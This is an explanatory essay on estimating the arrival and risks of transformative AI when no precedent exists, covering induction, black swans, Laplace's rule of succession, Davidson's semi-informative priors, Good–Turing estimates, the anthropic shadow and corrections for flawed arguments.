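# Forecasting transformative AI when the decisive events have no precedent

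## Events that are missing from a forecaster's data

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters try to predict when it might arrive and what it would do, mostly using past trends in computing power, the history of earlier technologies, and the record of earlier predictions. Transformative AI would be unprecedented, meaning that no event of its kind appears in these data.

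Forecasters also speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society rather than by its abilities, so a forecast of when AGI will be built is not a forecast of when AI will transform society. The economy could change slowly even after a laboratory built AGI, because firms and regulators take years to adapt. AI that remained worse than people at many tasks could still transform society if it automated a few important ones, such as scientific research. Forecasters also often adopt their own, more precise definitions of either term.

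The standard example of how reasoning from the past can fail comes from Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), in which a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Nassim Nicholas Taleb's version, in *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), uses a turkey that is fed for 1,000 days. Every meal strengthens the statistical case that people care about its welfare, so the case is strongest just before the turkey is killed on day 1,001.

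David Hume described the underlying problem in 1739. Anyone who infers the future from the past assumes that the future will resemble the past. Only experience could support that assumption, but an appeal to experience already relies on it. Russell restated the problem in *On Induction* (Standard Ebooks), the chapter that contains the chicken. He wrote that people have experience of "past futures", days that once lay ahead and then turned out much like the days before them, but not of "future futures".

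A forecaster can grant that induction works in general and still have to decide which regularities to project, and how far. Russell's example is the rule that unsupported bodies fall, which has exceptions such as balloons and aeroplanes. The laws of motion and gravitation explain both the rule and its exceptions, so they are safer to project. Russell's chicken, which expected the farmer to keep feeding it, projected a regularity that depended entirely on the farmer's plans.

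Russell also held that probability is always relative to certain data. Someone who has seen many white swans, and knows nothing else relevant, can soundly conclude that all swans are probably white, and a black swan would not show that the reasoning was bad. But if that person learns that colour varies widely within many animal species, the probability should fall even before a black swan is seen. The chicken could likewise have lowered its confidence that it would be fed by learning what happened to the previous year's chickens.

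On this view, a probability is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly a person expects something given the evidence they have. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of existing by a certain date should consider ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. The usual test of such probabilities is calibration, which means that events given a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time. This test requires many forecasts, so it can't be applied to a single forecast about a single event.

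Calibration also doesn't measure how serious a mistake is. Suppose the turkey had said each morning that it was 99.9% sure of being fed. It would have been right on 1,000 of 1,001 mornings, which is almost perfect calibration. Taleb separates decisions that depend only on whether a statement is true from decisions that also depend on the size of the consequences, and the turkey's problem is of the second kind.

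### Recorded, imagined and unimagined events

Some rare events do appear in the record. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI, mentions a 2022 report by Urbina and colleagues on a model called MegaSyn, which generated a range of toxic compounds, including the nerve agent VX. An analyst estimating how often AI systems produce designds for chemical weapons therefore has at least one documented case, but one case is little evidence of frequency. By Taleb's rule of thumb, it takes some 3,000 days of data to estimate the frequency of an event that happens about once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 or more for one that happens once in 5,000 days. Those figures also assume that the process stays the same throughout, which is doubtful for a technology that changes every few months.

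Other events are easy to describe but have never happened. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues use an example from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a terrorist makes and releases a biological weapon with an AI system's help. The concern is that few people are both able to make such a weapon and willing to use one, and that an AI system could teach those who have the motive. Analysts have no cases to count, so they turn to indirect evidence. In a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams of researchers played malign groups planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. That result applies to the models of the time, and Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later converge on something deadlier.

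People make numerical estimates for events of this sort. For example, a US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters 15,000 curies of caesium-137 from a particular street corner in Atlanta, although no such bomb has gone off in any city.

Some events are missing from the data because nobody has thought of them. Nobody can give a current example, because describing the event would make it an imagined one, but it is possible to say where one might come from. Shevlane and colleagues, whom Carpenter and colleagues quote, warned in 2023 that users of a released model might find new applications for it, or new ways of prompting it, that its developers had not anticipated. Any harm from a use that nobody has yet thought of would be an unimagined event. A new medicine, by contrast, may damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like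 and how harmful it is, so the open question is mostly how often it will occur. For advanced AI, the list of things that could go wrong is itself incomplete. Carpenter and colleagues build a formal model on this division between observed, imagined and unimagined events.

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight made a related distinction between "risk", where the probabilities are measurable, as with dice or a large pool of insured houses, and "uncertainty", where they are not. Carpenter and colleagues interpret Knightian uncertainty as a situation in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. They borrow the term "radical uncertainty" from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King for a situation in which people cannot even complete the list.

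Someone who treats probability as degree of belief can always name a number, but Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty still applies. A 10% estimate based on thousands of similar cases will barely change after one more case, whereas a 10% estimate for transformative AI by some date might double or halve after a single good argument.

The best-known name for a surprise of this general sort is "black swan", after the birds that Europeans met in Australia, having taken it for granted that all swans were white. Taleb gives three criteria in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan*:

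- The event lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility.
- It has an extreme impact.
- People afterwards construct explanations that make it look predictable.

The last criterion concerns how forecasters learn. Taleb (2004) argued in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected* that hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was, keeps people from learning properly from history.

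Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. By the same reasoning, transformative AI would be unprecedented for everyone but hardly a black swan for people who had spent years publishing probabilities for it. Taleb also distinguishes his subject from Hume's logical problem of induction, which concerns whether an exception is possible at all. Taleb is concerned with the outsized part that a few extreme events play in history and in the failure of predictions.

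### What "underweighting the tails" can mean

Critics often say that forecasting models underweight the tails, the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, because they are built on the past. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) argues that, as a general rule, forecasters should treat the future as more prone to extremes than the past. Its reasoning is that every estimate contains errors, the estimate of those errors contains errors too, and a forecaster who ignores this will set the range too narrow. The criticism usually combines three claims that need different remedies.

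One criticism of forecasters is that they treat a count of zero as a probability of zero. *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, a technical appendix to Taleb's book *Antifragile*, argues that someone can consistently believe an event has probability zero because the god Baal told him so, but not because he estimated it. An estimate has a margin of error, and since a probability can't be negative, the true value can only be higher than zero if the estimate is wrong. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year also has about a 60% chance of not happening in fifty years (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605), so an empty fifty-year record is weak evidence against a yearly chance of 1%. The remedy is a method that turns a run of zeros into a small positive probability, of which Laplace's rule of succession is the classic example.

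Another claim is that the curve a forecaster fits to past data falls off too fast, so the model allows for extreme outcomes but makes them far too improbable. Taleb cites a financial economist who was surprised in August 2007 by a string of market events that "would happen once in 10,000 years". Nobody has 10,000 years of market data, so the figure must have come from a theoretical model. Many different curves can fit the same observations yet imply very different probabilities for events outside their range. Taleb also describes a portfolio of derivatives tied to British interest rates, in which close to 99% of the variation between 1988 and 2008 came from the day the European Monetary System collapsed, so a risk model fitted to data up to the day before would have captured almost none of it.

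Some quantities don't behave like that portfolio. Taleb himself contrasts weight with wealth. Adding the heaviest person alive to a sample of 1,000 people barely changes their total weight, but adding Bill Gates enormously increases their total wealth. A forecaster therefore has to argue separately for each quantity that its curve falls off too fast. The remedy is to decide how much probability to give the extremes, using both the data and knowledge of what produces them. The mathematics of heavy tails exists for that purpose.

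The crudest form of this error treats the worst case so far as the worst possible. Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who wrote that a fool believes the tallest mountain he has seen is the tallest in the world. A passage from *Antifragile*, reproduced in Farnam Street's *The Lucretius Problem*, applies the idea to stress tests. Risk managers take the worst past recession or war as the worst that can come, and overlook that this event, when it happened, was worse than any known before it. Taleb also gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, which was built to withstand the worst earthquake in the historical record and was wrecked after a tsunami struck in 2011. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the statistical reason. When extremes are common enough to dominate, any past sample misses part of the distribution, so the highest value so far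 is a naive estimate of the highest value to come.

Econlib (2018), an economics site, gives a simpler argument that needs no assumption about distributions. The worst event that will ever happen is either the worst so far or something worse that is still to come. Let *M* be the badness of the worst event so far, *p* the chance that something worse is still to come, and *d* how much worse it would be on average. The expected badness of the worst event ever is then *M* + *pd*, which is larger than *M* unless *p* is zero.

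The argument is sound but weaker than it looks. It gives no value for *p* or *d*, and it covers all of time rather than any particular period. The worst event of the next ten years may well be milder than the worst of the past hundred.

The remaining claim is that the model omits the outcome that actually occurs. A probability model divides a total of 1 among the outcomes on its list, so an outcome that is not on the list gets a probability of zero, however much data the forecaster collects. Such an outcome is an unmodelled event, even if many people have imagined it. Suppose the turkey had fitted a distribution to the grams of feed it received each day. Giving more probability to extreme amounts would have prepared the turkey for a feast or a day of hunger, but not for slaughter. Similarly, a model that predicts the date of AGI by projecting the growth of computing power does not account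 for a treaty that halts large training runs unless somebody adds one. Forecasters can respond to this claim by reserving some probability for the chance that the model is wrong and by searching methodically for events it omits.

Some of the three claims are more secure than others. The claim that an empty record cannot establish a probability of zero is close to a matter of logic. Whether fitted curves fall off too fast is an empirical question, and the answer varies by quantity. All models leave things out, but an omitted event could just as well make the outcome less extreme as more extreme.

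### Surprises in both directions

All these cases can be called "inductive surprises", outcomes that were impossible or very unlikely according to a projection from past experience. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. Researchers on the brain and behaviour have formal definitions of surprise, which *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) classifies, but those serve a different purpose.

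A surprise can be an expected event that fails to happen. *On the Plumage of Birds* counts this as a black swan too, since the non-occurrence of something highly probable is itself highly improbable. The chicken was surprised in this way when a steady series stopped. Technology can also cause the opposite surprise by arriving early. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

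The history of AI supports two opposing projections. No AI system has yet changed society on the scale of the industrial revolution, so a forecaster who projects that record will expect the same next year. But AI systems have also kept growing more capable, and projecting that trend suggests they will become transformative before long. An early breakthrough would prove the first projection wrong, and a war that cut off the supply of advanced chips could prove the second wrong. Hume's problem gives no reason to prefer either, so the choice has to rest on what is driving each trend and what could stop it. Taking extremes more seriously does not in itself favour early dates either, because a forecaster who widens the range in both directions gives more probability to both very early and very late arrival, and less to the dates in between.

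## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Historians usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026, forecasters will have a record of 70 years of attempts and no success. Dividing successes by years gives a yearly chance of zero, which no finite record can justify. Pierre-Simon Laplace faced a similar problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. Dividing sunrises by days would make the next sunrise certain, even after only three days.

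Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, *p*, and began by giving every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equal weight. Statisticians call this starting point a uniform prior. For AGI, each year is a trial, and success means that somebody builds it. If the chance is *p*, a run of *n* failures has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, each value of *p* then keeps weight in proportion to that number. Seventy failures leave a yearly chance of 1% with about half its starting weight, and a yearly chance of 10% with less than a thousandth. The weights must still add up to 1, so the forecaster multiplies them all by *n* + 1. The chance of success next year is the average of *p* over the new weights:

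(*n* + 1) × ∫₀¹ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

With *s* successes in *n* trials, the same calculation gives (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. This is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 70 years without a success, the rule gives a chance of 1/72, or about 1.4%, for the next year.

Other starting points are just as defensible. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and near 1, on the idea that many things almost always happen or almost never do. It adds half a success and half a failure to the record, so 70 failures give 0.5/71, or 0.7% a year. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives a reason for putting more weight near 0. A uniform prior makes a chance between 0 and 0.0001 exactly as likely as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, yet many real processes succeed only in rare edge cases and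 would fall in the lower interval. The 70-year record can't show which prior is right, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of two.

Medical statisticians often use the rule of three when, for instance, no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. They find the largest chance, *p*, that would still leave a 5% probability of seeing no cases in *n* trials. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 70 yearly failures, this gives 4.3% a year. The rule needs no prior, but it yields only an upper bound. A yearly chance of one in a million is also consistent with the record, and using 4.3% as an estimate would triple Laplace's figure without any evidence.

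### The unit of time

The answer the rule of succession gives depends on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want the chance of another quiet decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 11/21, or about 52%. Finer divisions push the answer towards one half.

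The seismologists disagree because they began with different beliefs. One applied a uniform prior to the chance of a quiet decade, and the other applied it to the chance of a quiet year. Before looking at any data, the first therefore gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, and the second gave it only 1/11.

Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to replace the chance per trial with a rate, λ, the average number of events per year. If the rate is λ, then *T* years pass without an event with probability e^(−λ*T*). The simplest way to derive their formula is to give all rates equal weight at the start. After *T* empty years the weight on each rate is *T*e^(−λ*T*), and averaging the chance of a further *t* empty years over these weights gives

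*T*/(*T* + *t*) = 1/(1 + *t*/*T*)

The estimate depends only on the ratio of the forecast period to the period already passed without success, so measuring both in days, years or decades gives the same answer. After 70 years without AGI, the estimated chance of achieving it is 1.4% in the next year, 12.5% in the next ten years and 50% in the next 70. Laplace's rule gives almost the same figures when each trial is a year, because the difference between the two methods shrinks as the number of trials grows and is already small at 70.

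The formula still includes an imaginary success. Sevilla and Erdil would have preferred a prior that weights each rate by 1/λ, which favours rare events more strongly. But with no events on record, that prior gives the useless answer that the event is certain not to happen, so they add a success to make the calculation work. They warn that this makes low rates artificially unlikely, and that the rule performs badly when the record is short and there was good reason to expect a long wait.

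More data would make these choices less important. Using only the three most recent earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile, Sevilla and Erdil's preferred prior gives a 37.8% chance that there won't be another before 2030, while Laplace's rule applied to months gives 24%. Using 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, the figures are 44.4% and 39.5%, with Laplace's rule applied to years instead. The forecaster's starting assumptions matter most when the event has never happened.

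### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to improve those starting assumptions for AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). His definition of AGI also requires that the work cost no more than a human would charge for it. He asked what someone should believe in 2021 if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI existed yet.

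Laplace's rule gives that person a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. There had been 64 failed years by the end of 2020, and the chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or about 80%.

Davidson thinks this is too high because of what the same rule implies about 1956. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Observers at Dartmouth should not have believed that, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The excess shrinks as failures accumulate but never disappears. In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, he points out that the rule would also have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950 and a 50% chance that the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, would collapse in its first year. The estimate also depends on the length of a trial. The chance of AGI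 within ten years of 1956 falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

His alternative has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success assigned to the first attempt, before any failure.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.
- The start time is the point from which failures count, usually 1956.
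- The trial definition says what an attempt is, such as a calendar year or a given increase in computing power.

If *f* is the first-trial probability, *v* the number of virtual successes and *n* the number of failures so far, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(1/*f* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *f* is 1/2 and *v* is 1. Davidson chose *v* by asking which updates look reasonable. Suppose the estimated yearly chance starts at 1/100 and 50 years of failure follow. With a *v* of 0.1, the estimate drops to 1/600. Davidson considers this an overreaction, since 50 straight failures are more likely than not even when the yearly chance is 1%. With a *v* of 10, even 100 failures lower the estimate only to 1/110, which he considers too small a change. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and within that range the choice matters little if the first-trial probability is low.

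The first-trial probability matters far more. His central value is 1/300, which, with one virtual success, gives a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years of trying. The chance of success in the next *t* years is then *t*/(1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *t*). For the 16 years after 2020, that is 16/379, or 4.2%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a helpful illustrated summary, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability.

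The 64 failures reduce the yearly chance only slightly, from 1/300 to 1/364, because it was so low to begin with. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1% therefore can't justify that estimate by the past failures alone. They must have believed from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries, or know something else about AI that the calculation leaves out.

Davidson also varied the definition of a trial. He tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, because he didn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort required. The number of published AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for the number of researchers in American research and development as a whole, so trials were accumulating unusually fast in AI. This definition raised the estimate from 4% to 8%. Counting 1% increases in the computing power used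 for the largest training run raised it to about 15%. To forecast spending on computing power, he averaged a cautious assumption of $100 million on the largest run by 2036 and an aggressive one of $100 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so the industry probably passed the cautious figure more than a decade before 2036.

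Davidson combined the different versions, gave 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and then adjusted the weights according to how well each version fitted the absence of AGI so far. For example, if someone starts with equal weight on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the 64 failures cut the weight on 1/10 from a third to 7%. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%, and other inputs he considered plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

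### What another six years of failure change

The table applies the calendar-year version, with one virtual success, to a record that runs to the end of 2026. The middle column shows Davidson's results, and the right-hand column shows the same calculation with 70 failures and ten years left.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, after 64 failures (end of 2020) | AGI by 2036, after 70 failures (end of 2026) |
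|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Most of the decline reflects the fewer years left before the deadline. Over a new 16-year period, Laplace's rule would still give 18%. But the chance for any single year has also fallen, from 1/66 to 1/72 under Laplace's rule and from 1/364 to 1/370 with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Both calculations count only years, so they can't reflect progress toward the goal. The chance fell during six years in which AI systems became much more capable, and it would have fallen by the same amount if research had stood still.

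Davidson deliberately excluded this evidence because he wanted a starting point that did not depend on anyone's view of how close AI was to human ability. He advised people to adjust it afterwards. In 2021 he expected the short-run adjustment to be downward, because AI systems were then plainly far from AGI. He suggested assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which reduced his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Now that 2025 has passed, much more of the excluded evidence is available, and forecasts that use it generally put AGI much earlier than his method does. He also says that the method is of little use where a forecaster can measure what fraction of the work is complete, as with the number of transistors on a chip. This limitation applies to AGI only to the extent that current measures of AI ability track how much work remains, which forecasters dispute.

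### Are years really trials?

Research builds on earlier research, so successive attempts are not independent in the way coin tosses are. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* objected that the rule treats attempts as independent, even though technology improves over time and should make success more likely. Another commenter, responding to *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong, went further and called the method useless. In that commenter's view, there is no clear-cut "first trial" of AGI, so it makes no sense to assign one a probability, let alone derive the chances of later trials from it.

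Davidson concedes that a constant yearly chance is unrealistic. AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, yet his basic model gives 1957 the higher chance. A forecaster can start the count from a later year, but he admits this helps only partly, since the real chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero.

He therefore built versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements. To compare these fairly with the basic model, he held the chance of AGI within the first hundred years constant. The chance in the early decades drops sharply, but the estimate for 2036 rises only from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. A version in which the steps must happen in sequence also comes within a factor of two of the basic model after about fifty years.

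He also argues that the model doesn't need the concept of trials. It can instead describe how a person spreads probability over the total effort AGI might need. He expects that any other reasonable spread that reflected the same beliefs about difficulty would change the estimate for 2036 by less than a factor of two. He describes this argument as inconclusive.

The reply largely succeeds for the isolated person in the thought experiment. The step-by-step models match the simple one because that person has no idea how many steps remain, and there could be only one. Someone who can look at AI systems knows more, and that can change the estimate greatly. Davidson calculates that if three independent achievements were known to be outstanding in 2020, each with 64 years of failure behind it, Laplace's rule would give a 0.8% chance by 2036 instead of 20%. Evidence that most of the steps were complete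 would raise the estimate. The objection about constant chances is therefore a limited problem on its own, but the estimate still depends heavily on evidence about progress that the model leaves out.

### Choosing what to compare AGI with

Davidson derived his first-trial probability from four reference classes, which are sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. He estimated the base rate for each class, or how often the event occurs within it, and worked backward from that to the first-trial probability.

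The class he considers most relevant is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years, but all of them succeeded, so he discounts the figure and arrives at a cautious 1/300 and an optimistic 1/50. He also considers technologies that have transformed work and society. He counts perhaps two, which suggests a value below 1/130. Another class is mathematical conjectures. According to data from the research group AI Impacts, about one open problem in 170 is solved each year. This class has the best data of the four, but he trusts it least because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

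The remaining class, technologies that could transform society, serves as a check on the first-trial probability. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten of them, and giving each a high first-trial probability would imply an implausible number of such transformations per decade. This suggests a ceiling of about 1/100. The check also helps answer the worry that his method would make any imagined invention likely. For the philosopher's stone, for example, the method would use a much lower first-trial probability and a higher initial chance of impossibility, and it would count centuries of additional failures.

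Philosophers have long known that a single case belongs to many classes, which may have different base rates. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, nonetheless defends using base rates for events that look unique. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner argue that uniqueness is a matter of degree. The best forecasters in his tournaments, whom he calls superforecasters, searched for comparisons even when asked about the hunt for the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony or the standoff between Greece's left-wing government and its creditors. They first asked how often such events happen in similar situations, then adjusted for the details of the case. Forecasters who start with the details tend to construct a vivid story and choose a number that fits it.

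Critics reply that a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing the right reference class. AGI can be grouped with technologies that scientific fields eventually delivered, or with centuries of failed prophecies about the end of the world. Reviewers of Davidson's work suggested classes that included ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, complained in *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that people use a favoured class to end an argument. He accepted the method for repetitive cases, such as students predicting when they will finish assignments, but not for an event that differs from every member of the proposed class in important ways.

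Davidson's own numbers show how serious the complaint is. From the same reference class, ambitious technologies, he derived a lower bound of 1/3000 and an optimistic value of 1/50, which correspond in the table above to a 0.3% and a 7.8% chance of AGI by 2036. Tetlock's evidence doesn't settle which value to use, since most of the questions in his tournaments resolved within about a year and had many close precedents.

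But the complaint is weaker against a forecaster who uses several classes and explains the weight given to each, because critics can then dispute the weights. Someone who includes a class of failed prophecies, for instance, has to explain why prophets with no research programme tell us much about a field with thousands of researchers. Forecasters could also test the method on past cases. Davidson proposed listing the inventions that people in 1920 expected to matter and checking how well his approach would have predicted them, but he did not carry out the test.

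### How often technology jumps

Base rates can also inform forecasts of the speed of progress. Many forecasts extend a trend, so it helps to know how often trends have jumped. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts looked for jumps in about three dozen technological trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives, and summarised the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). For each new record, they calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented, and they classed a jump as large if it represented more than a century.

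Ten events clearly passed that test. They included the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the nuclear weapons of 1945 and a material discovered in 1987 that superconducted at a much higher temperature than any before it. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, clear jump.

That third overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers mostly chose trends in which they or others already suspected one. Large jumps occurred about once per thousand years of a trend's history. At that rate, a given measure of AI ability would have about a 1% chance of such a jump in the next decade. Someone who followed twenty unrelated measures would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one.

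As with earthquakes, the estimate depends on the unit, which here is either records or years. Large jumps made up 1.4% of new records but occurred in only 0.1% of years, because some trends go back to antiquity and went for centuries without a new record. AI researchers set records constantly, so the rate per record would imply far more jumps than the rate per year. Neither rate was estimated from anything like modern AI.

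A sudden jump in a measure may also transform nothing. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable failed after a few weeks, and regular service began only with another cable in 1866. The study is therefore better evidence about how far to trust a smooth trend than about the date of AGI. It gives some support to trend forecasts over a few years, but leaves a small chance that a measure will advance by decades' worth of progress at once.

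### Events of a new kind

A forecaster may also want to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has recorded. Suppose an analyst has sorted 40 reports of AI accidents into types, and 12 of the reports are the only example of their type. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next accident will be of a new type is 12/40, or 30%.

I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It works because if one of the 40 reports is set aside at random, there is a 30% chance that it is one of the 12 singletons, whose types don't appear in any of the other 39 reports. If the next accident comes from the same source as the others, its type should be new about as often.

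The method estimates the total probability of unseen types without requiring anyone to imagine them, which is useful if the worry is omissions. With 40 reports, though, the estimate is imprecise. If five other types had appeared exactly twice, the usual formula would give a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the reports. It can range from zero, if all 40 are filed under "software failure" and there are no singletons, to 100%, if every accident is treated as its own type. The method also assumes that the process behind the accidents stays the same, which is doubtful for AI.

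In *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992), the mathematician and philosopher of probability Sandy Zabell approaches the same problem starting from Laplace's rule, which requires a list of possible outcomes in advance. Augustus De Morgan suggested a way to drop that requirement in 1838 but didn't justify it. Zabell justifies it using later work by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman. The method assigns probabilities to the ways observations can fall into groups, without naming the groups beforehand. Under one resulting rule, the chance that the next observation is of a new type is θ/(*n* + θ), where *n* is the number of observations so far and θ expresses how varied the forecaster thinks the source is.

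If θ is 1, the chance that the next accident will be of a new type is only 2.4% after 40 reports. But θ can also be estimated from the data. If the 40 accidents belonged to 22 types, the best-fitting θ would be about 19, and the chance would be about a third, close to the Good–Turing figure. The agreement is reassuring, though both calculations rely on the same sorting of accidents into types. Neither estimates how harmful a new type would be, and a single new kind of disaster may matter more than twenty new kinds of minor fault.

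### When nobody would be left to count

The methods above treat an empty record as evidence that an event is rare. This inference is harder to justify when the event would have killed everyone who could have recorded it, because any civilisation that can examine its past will find no such event there, however dangerous that past was.

Survivors who estimate the risk of a catastrophe by counting past ones can underestimate it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of the same name. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability *P* of striking during some past period, and observers survive it with probability *Q*. Among worlds that still have observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, the share is only 9%, far below the true 50%. When *Q* is zero,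 no surviving world has a catastrophe in its past, so survivors can learn nothing about *P* from their history.

The main objection to treating survival as a given is that survival is itself evidence. Suppose two theories are equally plausible, and one gives a 50% chance and the other a 10% chance that a catastrophe would have killed everyone by now. People who take their survival as a given learn nothing from their clean record and continue to think the theories equally likely. But survival had a probability of 50% under the first theory and 90% under the second. Counting that evidence raises the probability of the safer theory to 64%, as an ordinary empty record would. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner facing a firing squad finds that every marksman has missed. He could not have observed the alternative, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on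 purpose.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow argument can answer that in a large enough universe some observers will survive whether the danger is high or low, so the existence of survivors proves little. Critics respond that survival on this planet is still more likely if the danger is low. The two sides disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and no calculation from the historical record can resolve that.

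The anthropic shadow is a small problem for forecasts of AGI itself. People would have noticed AGI's arrival unless it had killed everyone at once, so the 70 failures are ordinary evidence. The shadow matters more when someone argues that AI can't be an extinction risk because it has not caused an extinction. It matters less for disasters that would leave many survivors. With *P* at 50% and *Q* at 80%, for example, 44% of surviving worlds would have the catastrophe on record. Forecasters can avoid the dispute by using evidence that does not depend on anyone's survival where possible, such as craters on the Moon for asteroid impacts, but there is no equivalent for AI.

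## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

A probability estimated from a record with no events depends on assumptions, such as a yearly chance that never changes. If an assumption is false, the estimate can be far off even when the arithmetic is correct. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) show how to include the chance of a false assumption in the estimate. Their main example was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, but the method works for any probability that rests on an argument.

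Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* stand for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. The report supplies P(*X* | *A*), the probability of *X* given *A*. A reader wants P(*X*), which must also cover the case in which the argument is flawed:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*)P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*)P(not *A*)

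Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They imagine only a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and only a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe even if it is. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the published figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. The same correction applies to a claim that something is impossible, which only means that P(*X* | *A*), the probability of the event if the argument is sound, is zero.

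### How arguments fail

An argument can go wrong in its theory (a general account of how the world works), its model (which applies the theory to the case at hand) or its calculations (which produce the number). P(*A*) is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that the calculations are correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's mechanics can be adequate for an asteroid's path but not for an electron's.

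Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was a failure of theory. He estimated 20 to 40 million years from the planet's temperature and the conduction of heat, but didn't account for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was a failure of modelling. Its designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, to the explosion. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a failure of calculation, because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

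A forecast of AGI based on trends in computing power could fail because more computing power might not produce general ability, because the forecaster might have badly misjudged how much AGI requires, or because a spreadsheet formula might point to the wrong cell.

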